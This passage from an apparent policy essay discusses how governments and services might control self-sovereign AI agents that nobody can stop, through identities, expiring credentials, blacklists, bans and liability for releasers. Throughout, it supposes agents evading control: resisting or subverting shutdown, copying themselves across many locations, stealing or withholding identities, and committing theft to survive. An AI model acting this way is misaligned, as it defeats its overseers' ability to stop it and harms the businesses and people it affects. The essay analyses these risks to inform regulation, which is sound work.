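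Jim Sherlock, a security specialist quoted by IT Brew, recommends credentials that expire after a fixed time so that agents "don't operate in perpetuity". He was advising companies about their own agents, but a service could apply the same rule to outsiders' agents. Someone who deliberately released an agent could get around the rule by automating the renewals, unless the service required proof that a human was involved.

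Ball wants to go further and give every agent a permanent identity, somewhat like an American Social Security number. If a person's agent ordered a product or contacted a business, everyone involved could see whose agent it was. Self-sovereign agents would have identities too, but no person would be responsible for them. If such an agent committed a crime, businesses could refuse to deal with it and the authorities could freeze its assets, while law-abiding agents could keep trading.

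Ball would also restrict what self-sovereign agents can do in the physical world. He imagines agents buying all the houses on his street and bulldozing them, and suggests that only agents with a responsible human should be able to buy property or operate heavy machinery. Partly as a thought experiment, he also considers tying agents' identities to their models, so that if agents built on one model committed enough crimes, all the self-sovereign agents using it would be blacklisted. This would punish many agents that had done nothing wrong, but it would give AI companies a reason to care what happens to their models after release.

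The scheme would constrain uncooperative people who release agents only if services refused agents without an identity. If services checked identities only when agents offered them, a blacklisted agent could withhold its own. An agent might also steal an identity or pay a person to act for it. Ball admits that nobody is close to building the system, and doubts that the American government could lead the work, partly because the public distrusts federal identification schemes. He also insists that people should be able to speak anonymously online, which makes the system harder to design.

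WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes a more modest proposal in Congress, the Stop Rogue AI Act, announced on 9 September. It would have the government's standards institute write guidelines for tracking agents and verifying who built them. The guidelines would help organisations manage agents they know about, but a releaser working alone would have little reason to follow them.

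None of these controls could switch off all AI. Jason Rebholz, who runs a company that monitors agents, told IT Brew that a switch for all AI was nearly impossible at present and compared it to shutting down the internet worldwide. He advises organisations to control their own agents and keep other people's out. Hayum also thinks the United States should prepare for prevention to fail by limiting how much sovereign agents could do. An agent that nobody can stop may achieve little if most organisations keep it out, but a single attack on a poorly defended hospital could still do serious harm.

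### Whether to ban self-sovereign agents

Ball opposes a complete ban on self-sovereign agents. He thinks some could do useful work, and that excluding all of them from the legal economy would push them towards crime. He compares this to the War on Drugs, which he believes worsened the problems of drug production and use. He also thinks such agents will appear whatever governments do, and suggests that people might need more open-weight models to defend themselves.

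The argument about crime is plausible, at least for an agent with orders to survive. If nobody may hire it, theft is one of the few ways left to pay its bills. But an agent can also use lawful earnings to pay for more copies of itself. Tolerating such agents might therefore produce a larger population that mostly behaves well, which would be reassuring only while the good behavior lasted.

The comparison with drugs is weaker. Drug dealers serve customers who already want the product, so when one dealer is arrested, another can supply them. Few people seem to want an unstoppable agent for its own sake, and those who do can often get what they need from an agent with a shared off switch, as depositors can.

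Even if some release is inevitable, a law can change how many there are. In the invented example with 1,000 actors, suppose the threat of prison cut each actor's chance of releasing an agent from 0.2% to 0.02%. The chance of at least one release would fall from 86% to about 18%. If the law only halved each actor's chance, the expected number of releases would still fall from two to one, and investigators would have fewer agents to find.

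The nearest thing to such a law is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September. It would prohibit systems that surpass human intelligence or have dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert shutdown commands. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and courts could dissolve companies that broke the law, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill when its sponsors unveiled it on 23 September, according to Associated Press' *Bernie Sanders Unveils Bill to Ban Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

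Unlike the kill-switch bills, this bill could apply to a lone releaser, since its penalties cover people as well as companies. But it would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules, so people may oppose it for reasons unrelated to releasing agents. It might also miss some releases, such as a fairly simple agent that has no special ability to resist commands but is hard to stop because copies of it are running in twenty places.

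A narrower law could make it a crime to release an agent that nobody can stop, whatever model it uses. Ball himself thinks people may one day regard such releases as crimes, or at least as grave sins. His objection to driving agents out of the legal economy applies less strongly to this law, because it would punish the person who releases an agent and could leave open what happens to agents already running. It would also allow the police to act on preparations, which some people are not hiding carefully, since they have told a well-known writer that they plan to release swarms of agents.

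Hayum recommends making releasers liable for the harm their agents do. That could discourage someone with money to lose, but probably not a fanatic, a foreign government or anyone confident of staying anonymous. Any penalty has to work mainly by deterring the release, because once the agent is running and its maker has given up the keys, the maker may be unable to obey a court order to stop it.
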